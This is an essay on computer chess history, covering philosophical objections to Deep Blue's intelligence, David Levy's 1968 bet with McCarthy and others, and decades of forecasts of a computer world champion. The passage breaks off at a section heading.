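Many critics of Deep Blue held that its victory showed only a narrow skill, an ability at one task that does not transfer to others. Drew McDermott, who taught AI at Yale, thought Deep Blue had little intelligence because it could only play chess. The philosopher John Searle thought it did not understand even chess. François Chollet, a Google researcher writing in 2019, argued that intelligence lies in learning new skills, so no level of skill at one fixed game can demonstrate it.

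People often combine the objection that a machine's skill is narrow with the objection that it doesn't understand what it is doing. Van Gelder describes critics who held that Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess because it played without really thinking. The two objections need separate evidence, because a machine might understand only chess, or do many jobs without understanding any of them.

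### Dreyfus and Mac Hack

An earlier critic, Dreyfus (1965), expected computers to get stuck long before the championship. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, he mocked the chess programs of the day. The program by Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. He wrote that the only improvement in nine years seemed to be that machines now played poorly on a full board instead of a 6 × 6 one.

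Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then at MIT, thought that a chess player first "zeroes in" on a promising area, perhaps by noticing an undefended rook, and only then "counts out" the possible moves. In his view, a vague awareness of the whole board guides the first step, and a digital computer can do only the second. Programmers could write rules to narrow the search, but he expected the rules to become circular. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead and whether a forced checkmate is coming, and some of those things depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. If the programmer cuts the definition short, the program plays crudely. A person avoids the problem by making the idea of danger only as precise as the move requires.

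In 1967 Dreyfus lost a chess game to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Papert, the colleague who had arranged the game, describes the aftermath in a hostile memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). An AI newsletter reprinted the moves beside Dreyfus's words, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

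Dreyfus was right in that sentence, which describes the programs of 1965. He wrote that one program had lost to a ten-year-old, which the Chess.com article *MacHack Attack* misreports as a claim that no program could beat one. His game against Mac Hack proved little about machines, because he was by his own account a "rank amateur", as *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) notes. Mac Hack's American rating early in 1967 was 1239, which is weak even for a club player.

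But elsewhere in the report, Dreyfus did make predictions. He put chess and Go in a class of activities that digital computers could handle to "only a small extent", said that significant progress there would need an entirely different kind of computer, and wrote that the boundary was near. Papert argued that if Mac Hack counted as significant progress, Dreyfus was wrong about chess, and if it did not count because it was no champion, the boundary lay above ordinary human play and so was not near. Papert also complained that Dreyfus had judged all digital computers by the tiny ones of the 1950s, without asking what a machine with a million times the capacity could do.

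Deep Blue proved Dreyfus wrong, at least about chess. He made much the same mistake as Newell, Shaw and Simon, who also believed that great chess needs human-like thought. They concluded from this that a champion program would think like a human, while he expected that digital computers would not get far. His description of human play has held up better than his forecast. AlphaGo's combination of networks and search fairly closely resembles the zeroing in and counting out he described, but it runs on digital computers.

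### Doing only one thing

Once a machine had won, critics argued about what the win was worth instead of whether it was possible. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the long version of a New York Times article from the week of the victory, admitted that he had expected computers to need many more years. He still thought Deep Blue was too narrow to be intelligent. It could win a game of chess but could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won. McDermott considered breadth, the ability to respond creatively to a wide variety of situations, the essence of intelligence. He ended by calling Deep Blue "a little bit" intelligent, since it knew a great deal about one very small area.

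Van Gelder traces this argument to the seventeenth-century philosopher René Descartes, who proposed two ways to tell a person from an automaton. One was to see whether it could hold a conversation. The other was to try it at many different tasks, because a machine built for one job would fail at others, while people can apply their reason to anything. Deep Blue failed both tests, since it could not hold a conversation or play even checkers.

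Van Gelder distinguishes formal intelligence, which works in closed and exactly defined domains such as chess, from common sense, which deals with situations where anything might turn out to matter. He still credited Deep Blue with some intelligence, of the formal kind, but with no common sense. He and McDermott agree on what the machine could and could not do, so they disagree about little except how to use the word "intelligence".

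The argument from breadth holds up so well against Deep Blue because it rests on that list, which anyone could check. For the same reason, it does not count against a machine that can do more. Van Gelder guessed in 1997 that machines might take centuries to acquire common sense, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* observes that by 2022 language models could write college-level essays and pass professional exams. A critic who relies on breadth has to examine each new machine separately.

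### Hard for people, easy for machines

Some people expected a chess champion to be good at other things because a person who can do a difficult task can usually do easy ones too. A chess grandmaster, for example, can also pick up a bishop. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that machines do not follow this pattern. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he recalled that in the early 1970s, when researchers attached cameras and robot arms to their computers, programs for pure reasoning worked about as well and as fast as college freshmen. The best robot programs, however, took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table and often failed, performing much worse than a six-month-old child.

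His essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) explains the difference by how much work each task takes for computers and for people. A computer does arithmetic with as few switching operations as possible, whereas people calculate laboriously. But on a computer that ran a million instructions a second, a single picture filled the memory and took hours to analyze seriously, while human vision does much more, many times a second. People call seeing easy because they don't notice the effort.

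How hard a task is for people is therefore an unreliable measure of a machine's ability. Suppose someone lists four tasks in order of difficulty for people: picking up a block, playing checkers, solving calculus problems and beating the world chess champion. A person who can do the last task can do the other three. But by 1965 computers were solving calculus problems and playing good checkers, though they could not yet pick up the block. A machine's victory over the chess champion is thus no evidence that it can do the tasks people find easier.

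Deep Blue's hardware shows how little of a champion machine's computing power may be available for other work. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec estimated that its special chess chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running 3 trillion instructions per second. Its general-purpose hardware ran only 1 billion. By this estimate, Deep Blue had about one three-thousandth as much power for other tasks as it had for chess.

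One response is to test machines on tasks that people find easy. Time's *Can Machines Think?* made a similar suggestion in 1996, arguing that if human dignity must rest on some feat, it should be one the average person can manage. That would correct the bias toward chess, but a single easy task can be just as misleading. Van Gelder mentions machines that shear sheep better than people do. Shearing takes good control of a moving blade on a live animal, yet nobody expects these machines to be able to do other manual tasks, such as knitting a jumper.

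### Playing without understanding

Searle's objection applies however many things a machine can do. He made it in April 1999, when he reviewed a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil for The New York Review of Books. He asked readers to imagine a man who cannot play chess, locked in a room. People pass him symbols that, unknown to him, stand for chess positions. He looks up each one in a rule book and passes back the symbols it prescribes. With a good enough rule book he wins, and the people outside conclude that he understands chess, though he understands nothing about it. Searle argued that if following the program does not make the man understand chess, running it is not enough to make any computer understand chess either. The machine's symbols could equally stand for baseball plays or dance steps. He concluded that Deep Blue was about as relevant to human psychology as a pocket calculator.

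Turing's chess program on paper is a precedent for this set-up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can carry out the program's steps without otherwise knowing how to play chess.

Kurzweil replied in The New York Review of Books that the man is only one part of the system, like a computer's central processor. He said that he understands English although none of his neurons does, and that the understanding in the room likewise belongs to the whole pattern of rules and notes. Searle answered that the man fails because he cannot get from the symbols to their meanings, and that the whole computer cannot either. Neither persuaded the other. Kurzweil showed that the man's ignorance does not prove the system's ignorance, but this is not a reason to think the system understands.

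McDermott had already answered a simpler version of the complaint, that Deep Blue searched through positions "blindly" without understanding them. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to build it from unintelligent parts, and that a single neuron is as blind as a single step of a search. When people told him that grandmasters do not examine 200 million positions a second, he asked how they knew, since most of what goes on in a mind is unconscious. Like Cozzie, he suggested that a grandmaster may rely heavily on matching the board against remembered positions. We call it insight when the right one "just occurs" to the player, but a computer doing the same thing would look stupid because its laborious checking would be visible.

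McDermott added that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter had used almost the same comparison in 1996 to say that the machine avoided the need for thought. McDermott's version is the better one on the objection that the machine works blindly, because planes do fly. But it doesn't refute Searle, who accepted that something other than neurons might produce a mind and denied only that shuffling symbols is enough.

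Searle's argument has a more practical defect as a way to judge milestones, because it cannot show that a skill is narrow. He granted, for the sake of argument, that computers would eventually do everything Kurzweil predicted. On his view, a machine that ran a company, proved theorems and held conversations would understand no more than Deep Blue did. He may be right, but his argument then gives no reason to expect a champion chess machine to be bad at anything else.

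### Skill that developers can buy

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill at a task need not reflect general ability, because developers can produce skill at a known task by building in knowledge of it, as Deep Blue's team did, or by supplying enormous amounts of training data. Chollet's extreme example is a table that stores a good response for each of a huge number of situations and, in a new situation, uses the response stored for the most similar one. With enough data, the table would play any video game well, but it would never get better at dealing with unfamiliar situations.

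AlphaGo learned much of its skill, so nobody could dismiss it as a set of rules typed in by experts. Chollet allows that a learning machine may be intelligent, but says that a high score alone does not show it. OpenAI trained its program Five on 45,000 years' worth of play at the video game Dota 2. Five beat top human players at a reduced version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Within days of its release to the public, players well below that level found ways to beat it reliably.

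Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, over a stated range of tasks that he calls its scope. Simplified, his formula is:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [value of the task × skill reached × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)]

He measures the last three terms by the length of computer programs. Suppose the shortest program that plays some game well enough is 1,000 bits long. If a programmer who already has the system's starting code needs 900 more bits to produce that program, the system's priors are 0.1. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives in training, also as a fraction of the 1,000 bits. Generalization difficulty is the fraction of the 1,000 bits still missing when the programmer has both the starting code and the shortest program that does perfectly in training. If it is zero, the system could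 succeed without dealing with anything new.

The made-up figures below compare three systems that reach the same skill at the same task, with value and skill both set to 1.

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| Program with the solution built in | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

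The slow learner's experience can exceed 1 because useful information counts again each time the system fails to learn it. All three would get the same result on a test of playing strength.

The formula leaves out how much computation a program needs, which Chollet mentions only as something one could add. This is a serious gap for chess. The shortest program that plays perfectly is something like Shannon's exhaustive search, which fits in a few pages of code but would never finish choosing its first move. Measured by length alone, it is an excellent solution. A good chess program finds strong moves in a few minutes, and the formula doesn't measure that.

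Chollet does not claim that his definition of intelligence is the only true one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, questions whether efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one manifestation. Chollet's case against game milestones requires only the second point. If developers can reach champion strength without building an efficient learner, a program's champion strength is poor evidence that it learns efficiently.

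### The "AI effect"

Supporters of AI reply that all these critics keep changing what counts as intelligence. Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever a computer did something clever, such as playing good checkers, critics said "that's not thinking". People call this the AI effect. Chollet also quotes the writer Reed as saying that a person who beat the world chess champion would be considered very bright, but a machine loses that credit as soon as people know how it works.

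Chollet answers Reed's comparison. People have to learn chess, and they do so using abilities that would serve for many other things, so a person's superb play is good evidence of those abilities. Engineers gave Deep Blue its skill, so the intelligence, he argues, was in the process of building the program, and critics of the AI effect mistake the program for that process. It is therefore consistent to be more impressed by Kasparov's chess than by Deep Blue's, even when Deep Blue wins.

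The charge of changing the standard is fairer against people who named chess as the test and withdrew it after a machine passed. Hofstadter did roughly that, though he said openly that he had changed his mind. The charge does not fit McCarthy, who wrote eight years before the match that such a win would teach little. It also does not fit critics who commit to a replacement test, as Chollet did when he published a set of unfamiliar puzzles called ARC with his definition of intelligence.

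## The 1968 wager and its settlement

David Levy's bet with John McCarthy set a chess player's judgement against that of some leading AI researchers. Most of the details come from Levy, who told the story briefly in *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) and at length in a 2005 interview, the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006).

### The party in Edinburgh

In August 1968 Levy was 23. He had won the Scottish championship that year and earned £895 a year teaching students to program at the University of Glasgow. Donald Michie invited him to a workshop on machine intelligence in Edinburgh. At a party one evening, McCarthy brought out a chess set, played Levy and lost. McCarthy then said that Levy might be able to beat him, but that within ten years a program would be able to beat Levy.

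Levy thought this was nonsense. A few weeks earlier he had easily beaten a program from the early 1960s on show at a conference in the city. Chess Scotland's *New York* (2003) quotes him as saying that McCarthy was "light-years ahead" of him in computer science but knew much less about chess, and so underestimated the problem. Levy offered to bet £500, more than half his annual salary, without expecting McCarthy to accept. McCarthy called over to Michie, who was sitting on the floor nearby, and Michie asked for half of the bet. They shook hands on it. Levy would win if no program had beaten him by the end of August 1978.

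Levy then looked for more takers. At Michie's workshop the following year, Seymour Papert of MIT was even more confident than McCarthy and offered to bet on five years instead of ten. Levy said that would be unfair to Papert and bet him £250 on the ten-year terms instead. Ed Kozdrowicki, who had co-written a chess program called COKO, took another £250 in the early 1970s. In about 1974 Michie telephoned to raise his share from £250 to £500. He also made a side bet that if Levy lost, it would be to a program Michie had helped develop.

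| Levy's opponent | Joined | Final stake | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| John McCarthy | 1968 | £250 | Yes |
| Donald Michie | 1968, raised about 1974 | £500 | Yes |
| Seymour Papert | about 1969 | £250 | Yes |
| Ed Kozdrowicki | early 1970s | £250 | No |
| Total | | £1,250 | £1,000 |

The last column comes from a February 1979 letter, reprinted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy*, which Levy published because so many people had asked him whether his four opponents in the wager had all paid. Three paid promptly, but Kozdrowicki did not respond helpfully to several calls and letters.

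Nobody wrote the terms down. "Beating" Levy could have meant winning a single game or a match, and McCarthy had not said how fast the games would be. Levy would have lost under the loosest reading, because by 1977 the program Chess 4.5 had beaten him at blitz, a very fast form of the game. In practice everyone took the bet to mean a match at tournament speed. Nobody ever settled how many games a match needed, what computer the program could use, or whether Levy had to accept every challenge.

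The bet also named Levy instead of a standard of play, and he improved, so McCarthy and Michie ended up betting against a somewhat stronger player than the one they had met at the party. Levy became an International Master only in 1969, although many accounts say 1968. He earned the title at a qualifying event for the world championship, where he had expected to finish near the bottom. A special rule gave the title to anyone who scored two-thirds of the points there, instead of requiring the usual three strong results.

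### Accounts that disagree

The most important disagreement is about what McCarthy predicted. Douglas (1978), in *Chess 4.7 versus David Levy*, wrote that McCarthy and Michie expected a computer to be world champion within ten years, and that Levy replied that no computer would even beat him. ChessBase's *Computer chess history* gives the same account. In both of Levy's accounts, McCarthy spoke only of a computer beating Levy. Douglas published first and helped run the computer's side of the 1978 match, so his version deserves some weight. But Levy took part in the conversation, and a remark about beating him follows naturally from the game he had just won.

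In both versions, the bet was on whether a program would beat Levy, not the world champion. Confusing the two makes McCarthy's prediction look further off than it was. A program first beat Levy in a match in 1989, 11 years after the deadline, but none beat the world champion in a match until 1997, 19 years after it.

Accounts also differ about the money and who put it up. The biographical note to Levy's *David Levy on Kasparov vs X3D Fritz* (2003) says that McCarthy bet the whole £500 and Michie joined later. Both of Levy's full accounts say that Michie took half of the bet immediately. The Computer History Museum's caption *International Master David Levy ponders next move against CHESS 4.6 running on* names only McCarthy and gives the wrong version of the program. Chess Scotland gives the total as £1,000, which was the figure before Michie raised his stake. Ginger_GM, in *The History of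 Computer Chess*, says that £500 was worth about £1,250 "in today's money". This probably confuses two figures, because Levy and Newborn give the 1968 value of £500 as $1,250, and the bets eventually totalled £1,250.

### The match against Chess 4.7

For most of the decade no program was good enough to be worth a formal match, as Levy wrote in a passage in the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. That changed in 1977, when Chess 4.5, by David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University, began doing well in human tournaments. Levy played two-game matches against it and other leading programs, including the Soviet Kaissa. He won the first game each time, so he could no longer lose the match.

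The deciding six-game match began in Toronto on 26 August 1978. Levy sat in a soundproof glass booth at the Canadian National Exhibition and played Chess 4.7, which ran on a large computer in Minnesota and sent its moves by telephone. According to Douglas, Levy needed only three points to keep his money, since a 3–3 tie would not be a defeat. The experts in Toronto expected him to score them in the first three games.

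| Game | Levy's colour | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | Draw | 64 |
| 2 | Black | Levy won | 37 |
| 3 | White | Levy won | 42 |
| 4 | Black | Chess 4.7 won | 56 |
| 5 | White | Levy won | 43 |

Levy won 3½–1½, and the players skipped the sixth game. A score of 4½–1½ also circulates, but it adds up to six points, which would require six games.

Levy's strategy relied on the fact that the program could search only a limited number of moves ahead. He checked each of his moves for short tactical sequences, of three, five or perhaps seven moves, that would win the program a piece. If there were none, he could make moves whose purpose would appear only much later, beyond the reach of the search. He said the program simply played the current position. Now and then it weakened a part of the board that he planned to attack later.

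In a 1979 *Omni* interview excerpted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, Levy described a related weakness called the horizon effect. Suppose a program searches four moves ahead and finds that it will lose a knight on the fourth. It cannot save the knight, but giving up a pawn delays the loss to the fifth move, beyond the reach of its search. The search therefore scores the pawn sacrifice as a loss of 1 point instead of 3, and the program gives up the pawn. On its next turn the knight is in danger again, and the program may give up something else. It eventually loses the knight as well as everything it gave up to delay the loss.

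Game 1 showed that slow play had risks too. Levy spent eight and a half minutes on his twelfth move, a quiet push of the pawn in front of his rook. Chess 4.7 used the time to search further and found a knight sacrifice that won material by force. Its operators believed it had not planned the sacrifice when it advanced the knight one move earlier. Levy later said he would have resigned at once if a human master had played the sacrifice against him. He played on because he expected to outplay a computer in the endgame, and he managed to draw.

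In game 2 Levy exploited a mistake in the program's evaluation function. When he played the Sicilian Defence, a common reply to White's king's pawn opening, the Northwestern program tended to exchange a pair of knights because this left Black with an isolated pawn, which its rules counted as weak. Levy knew that the isolated pawn hardly matters in this opening, while the exchange gives Black more pawns in the centre and an open line for a rook. He had used the trick in April 1977, when he deliberately played an inferior move so that the program would have to stop following its stored opening moves and choose its own. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978* records the program making the same exchange in Toronto, on move 8 of game 2. Levy moved a rook to the open line on his next turn and won the game.

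Game 3 took place on 2 September. By then the ten years, as Levy described them, had run out with Levy leading 1½–½, but both sides let the match decide the bet. Levy opened with a set-up he knew well from the Sicilian, with the colours reversed and an extra move. The queens came off the board on move 19, and one of his pawns advanced to within a square of promotion.

With 2½ points, Levy now needed only a draw, but he decided to see what would happen if he played sharp, tactical chess. He had been spending his evenings on Yonge Street in Toronto, where a street player named Josef Smolij taught a risky opening he called the "Smash-Crash" Gambit for 50 cents a lesson. Levy tried it against Chess 4.7, and Smolij complained that it was for use against people, not machines. On move 47 the masters watching thought the program was about to lose material, but they had missed that it could give check,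 and it won nine moves later. Douglas called this the first computer victory over a master in tournament-level play.

Levy went back to slow play in game 5 and won. He thought he could have won the match 3½–½ by avoiding the gambit, and he estimated that the program was at least 200 rating points weaker than he was. Game 4, in effect an experiment with a different style of play, showed that the program was already dangerous in games that depended on calculation. In a game for German television in February 1979, he gave up a knight on his fifth move against the next version, Chess 4.8, and managed only a draw after 89 moves.

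### From Cray Blitz to Deep Thought

By his recollection, Levy made another bet early in 1979, wagering $1,000 with Dan McCracken, who wrote well-known programming textbooks, that he would stay unbeaten for five more years. In 1984 he played Cray Blitz, the computer world champion, and won 4–0, although he thought one game may have been a forfeit after a hardware fault. He had trained with another International Master, Danny Kopec, on what he called the "do-nothing" strategy, a refinement of his approach in Toronto.

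Levy then stopped betting because he saw that programs were making serious progress. But a $5,000 prize remained for the first program to beat him in a match, with $1,000 from Levy and $4,000 from Omni. In 2005 Levy recalled arranging the prize after the Cray Blitz match, but he was probably mistaken, since Douglas reported in December 1978 that Levy was already offering $5,000.

Deep Thought won the prize against Levy in London on 12 and 13 December 1989. Peter Jansen, who sat opposite Levy and made the machine's moves, was "a player of modest standards", according to Thompson (1990) in *ComputerChess History*. Levy got a good position in the first game but lost the game, and he resigned the third after 22 moves. He had predicted a 4–0 defeat, but the Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Deep Thought 1989* quotes Jansen as saying that the betting odds before the match strongly favoured Levy.

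Levy had not played seriously for more than ten years and was badly out of practice, but he said Deep Thought was stronger than he had been at his best. A program probably became able to beat the Levy of 1978 between the 1984 and 1989 matches, so the 21 years usually given for McCarthy's ten-year prediction to come true is an upper limit.

### What the stakes reveal

An even-money bet shows which side of 50% each person is on. If p is the probability that a program beats Levy by the deadline, his average gain from a £500 bet is

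500 × (1 − p) − 500 × p = 500 × (1 − 2p)

This is positive only if p is below one half. So if the bettors cared only about money, Levy thought a program would probably fail, and McCarthy and Michie thought one would probably succeed. But someone who gave a program a 51% chance and someone who gave it a 99% chance would both have taken McCarthy's side.

The size of a stake can reveal a little more, because people usually want better than even chances before they risk much of what they own. Suppose that Levy's total wealth was one year's salary, and that he cared about percentage changes in his wealth, so that halving it would hurt as much as doubling it would please him. He would then need a chance of winning of at least

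ln(895/395) / [ln(895/395) + ln(1395/895)] = 0.65

Levy should not have offered the bet unless he was at least 65% sure, and by his own account he was certain. £250 was presumably a much smaller share of McCarthy's income as a Stanford professor, so his stake is weaker evidence of his confidence.

How badly McCarthy's prediction failed depends on how confident he was. Suppose a program had the same chance of beating Levy each year. If McCarthy thought a program had an even chance of winning within ten years, he should have given Levy a 23% chance of lasting 21 years (0.5 to the power 2.1), and he was somewhat too optimistic. If he was 90% sure, he should have given Levy only a 0.8% chance of lasting that long, and he was badly wrong. These figures are only a guide, because the real chance rose from year to year as programs improved. In Levy's 2005 account McCarthy said he was "sure", but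 in the 1982 account he only "thought" so.

Papert did worse. An even chance within five years, starting in 1969, gives Levy only a 6% chance of lasting until 1989.

### McCarthy's letter and Levy's own prediction

McCarthy sent a friendly letter with his cheque. As Levy remembered it, McCarthy did not mind losing, because he had expected Levy to lose to an intelligent program. He was sorry that all the real progress had come from brute force. This fits what McCarthy later published about computer chess, so it was probably more than an excuse. His prediction still failed, because no program of either kind had beaten Levy by 1978. Deep Thought, which beat him in 1989, was a fast searcher of the sort McCarthy regretted. The bet's terms did not mention method, so Deep Thought would have won it for McCarthy if it had beaten Levy by 1978, but his reason for expecting a win would still have been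 wrong.

Levy erred in the opposite direction. In December 1973 he wrote in the magazine Chess Life & Review that he would clearly win the bet, and would still win it if the term were ten years longer. He was also tempted to speculate that no program would become an International Master before 2000, and that an electronic world champion "belongs only in the pages of a science fiction book".

He was right about the extra ten years, which would have ended in August 1988. He was still unbeaten then, though he had not played a leading program in a match since 1984. The rest of the forecast failed. A machine that beats an International Master 4–0 clearly plays at that level, and Deep Thought did so ten years before the forecast ran out. The part about International Masters could be defended only on the technicality that FIDE gives its titles to people. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

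Levy's stated reason was the lack of conceptual progress in more than 20 years. He and McCarthy both assumed that a strong program would need new ideas about how to play chess, and they disagreed only about whether those ideas would arrive. McCarthy expected them and was too optimistic about 1978. Levy did not, and he was right about 1978 but wrong about the longer term, because faster computers made programs stronger without new ideas.

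Levy changed his mind quickly. At the first computer world championship, in Stockholm in 1974, he told the audience that he would be very surprised if one of the American programs sacrificed a piece for a better position, which it then did. After the Toronto match he wrote that his opponent had been much stronger than he had thought possible in 1968. In the Omni interview he was "absolutely sure" that a computer would eventually be world champion. He thought computers might be 100,000 to a million times faster within a decade, which would let them win by sheer force, but he said he would much prefer a champion that examined a few possibilities intelligently.

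Levy's new reason was better than his old one, although he greatly overestimated how much extra speed programs would need. He said that the top programs of 1979 looked at up to two million positions per move. Deep Blue, 18 years later, could look at 36 billion in three minutes, which was 18,000 times as many.

### What one bet can show about experts

The four who lost the bet were not a fair sample of the field, though people sometimes cite it as proof that AI experts are too optimistic. Levy heard McCarthy make a bold claim and challenged him on it, then offered shares of the bet to others who sounded confident. Researchers who agreed with Levy had no reason to bet against him. One article in Creative Computing (1977) assumed that programmers would fail to beat him and that he would collect his money the next year.

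One outcome decided all four lost stakes, so they do not amount to four failed predictions. Levy's single success is also weak evidence of skill. Suppose he was equally likely to be a forecaster who is right 90% of the time or one who is right half the time. Winning one bet raises the probability that he is the better forecaster from 50% to 64%.

Levy's other bets show how much can depend on who accepts. In 1974 he bet the programmers of CHAOS $100 that within a year they could not make a computer correctly play the ending of rook and pawn against rook. They paid, admitting that the task was so hard they had not started. In 1977 he made a similar bet with Vladimir Arlazarov, one of the creators of Kaissa, staking a case of Scotch against a case of vodka, and lost about a year later. Several of Arlazarov's colleagues had published a computer analysis of a rook ending in August 1977, so Arlazarov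 may well have known when he accepted that the problem was nearly solved.

Ken Thompson, a programmer at Bell Laboratories, had heard Levy say in 1974 that computers would never master this ending. That night he worked out that a computer could store the correct answer for every position in a table and look it up, without searching ahead. When he explained this the next day, Levy objected that the ending took too many moves. Levy was thinking of the programs he knew, which had to search through those moves, and did not accept that a table would avoid the problem.

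## Forecasts of a computer chess champion, and Deep Blue

McCarthy's lost bet helped give AI researchers a reputation for promising too much too soon. Chess is a good test of whether they deserved it, because people had been forecasting a computer champion for 40 years when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997. The most famous forecast was 30 years too early. But by the late 1980s the typical specialist expected a computer to win slightly later than it did, and just before the match most experts still expected Kasparov to win.

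### The ten-year prediction of 1957

According to the publisher's summary of Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Simon forecast a computer chess champion at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. A chess expert quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki recalls the forecast from a presidential address in 1956, and says he laughed because he "knew too much about chess".

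Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". He also predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem, that one would write music that critics took seriously, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes his reasons. One program could already discover proofs in logic, another played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and a computer in Illinois composed music. Several others could handle "the rudiments of chess". Simon warned that successful examples were "still very few", but he thought research was moving fast. He had no way to measure how far the chess programs were from champion level.

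The forecast failed even allowing for its exception about the rules, because the best-known program of 1967, Mac Hack, was weaker than many club players. Even so, Simon defended all four predictions in 1998, when the philosopher William Rapaport wrote to ask where they had appeared. In their exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. He may have meant that he had foreseen the direction of events, but the chess victory took four times as long as he had allowed.

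### What players and programmers expected

Few chess players shared Simon's optimism. Winter's *Chess and Computers* quotes a 1963 report of a Moscow television debate on whether the world champion in 2000 would be a man or a machine. Yuri Averbakh thought a machine would be able to compete with masters and even grandmasters in about 35 years. Vasily Smyslov, a former world champion, compared chess to music and said that no machine could play it better than a man. David Bronstein correctly guessed that people and machines would have separate championships. In 2004 Smyslov checked one of his best games with a computer, found one mistake after another, and admitted that the computer "can outdo anyone now".

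Programmers disagreed about when a computer would become chess champion. At a North American computer championship in the early 1980s, Monroe Newborn predicted it would happen within five years, while Ken Thompson thought it would take more than 20. Kathe and Dan Spracklen, who wrote chess programs for home computers, guessed 15, which was almost exactly right. A few people said never, but the most common prediction was by 2000 or shortly after. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, which does not name the panellists, a panel at the 1984 conference of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human.

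Opinion shifted after Deep Thought beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen in November 1988. Ten months earlier, a journalist had asked Kasparov whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he had answered "No way". Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) recalled that answer in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* and predicted that their next machine would beat Kasparov too, "perhaps as soon as 1992". They based this partly on the past relation between speed and playing strength. Early in 1989, Hans Berliner, who built the rival machine Hitech, had given a similar date. Rocks, who reported Berliner's forecast in *‘Deep Thought’ in chess*, commented that programmers had always been wildly optimistic, but that writers who said "never" had been proved wrong.

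The best evidence of when specialists expected a computer to beat the world chess champion is a poll of 43 computer scientists and strong players at the 1989 world computer championship in Edmonton. Levy and Newborn published the answers in a 1991 book, and a contributor summarised them in an online discussion, Phelps's *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (1993). The average answer was 2005, excluding anyone who said never, and the median was about 2000. Hsu said 1994, Levy said 2014, and one programmer, David Cahlander, said never.

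The table compares these forecasts with what happened. "Too early" means that the forecaster expected the event earlier than it happened. Unless a row lists a different event, the event is a computer beating the world champion in a match.

| Forecaster | Made | Predicted date | Actual date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | by 1967 | 1997 | 30 years too early |
| Averbakh (machine competes with grandmasters) | 1963 | about 1998 | 1988 | 10 years too late |
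| Smyslov | 1963 | never | 1997 | – |
| ACM panel | 1984 | no agreement | 1997 | – |
| Kasparov (machine beats a grandmaster) | January 1988 | not before 2000 | 1988 | at least 11 years too late |
| Berliner | early 1989 | by 1992 | 1997 | 5 years too early |
| Edmonton poll, median | 1989 | about 2000 | 1997 | 3 years too late |
| Edmonton poll, average | 1989 | 2005 | 1997 | 8 years too late |
| Kasparov | November 1989 | not before 2001 | 1997 | at least 4 years too late |
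| Jim Adams of the ACM | early 1990 | by 1994 | 1997 | 3 years too early |
| Hsu and colleagues | 1990 | perhaps 1992 | 1997 | up to 5 years too early |
| Robert Hyatt | 1993 | 2010–2020 | 1997 | 13–23 years too late |
| McDermott | 1996 | "many years" away | 1997 | too late, no date given |

Peterson's *Beating the Computer at CHESS* (1989) reports Kasparov's forecast of November 1989, and COMPUTE!'s *Deep Thought* (1990) reports Adams's. Kasparov made a bolder forecast in a French magazine, also in 1989: "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" (Winter's translation).

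After 1988, the people who expected the victory too soon were mostly building the machines or close to those who were, but inside knowledge could also lead to forecasts that were too late. Hyatt, the main author of Cray Blitz, had said 2000 in the Edmonton poll, but by 1993 he had changed his forecast to 2010 or later. He had spent a couple of years working on the isolated passed pawn, which has no enemy pawn to stop it and no neighbouring pawn to defend it. Such a pawn wins some games and loses others. Hyatt could usually tell which from looking at the board, but his program could not search far enough ahead to find out. He was right about this weakness but wrong to think that programmers had to fix it before a machine could beat the champion.

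Several amateurs in the same discussion did better than him, with guesses of 1996, 2003 and 2008. This fits a more general result. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) compared forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive and saw no visible difference between the dates given by experts and non-experts.

Some of the disagreement came from vague wording, because the Edmonton question was only when a program would "defeat" the champion. One contributor in 1993 gave two answers, 1996 for a single game and 2020 for a match. The first was exactly right and the second was 23 years too late. Another thought that no champion would ever agree to a match once a machine had won a game. A third, Steven Edwards, had won $50 by betting that a program would reach an American rating of 2400 by the end of 1990. He went double or nothing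 on a program reaching world champion level by the end of 1995, either by its rating or by winning a match. Deep Blue won its match 16 months after that deadline.

### The forecasts that people remember

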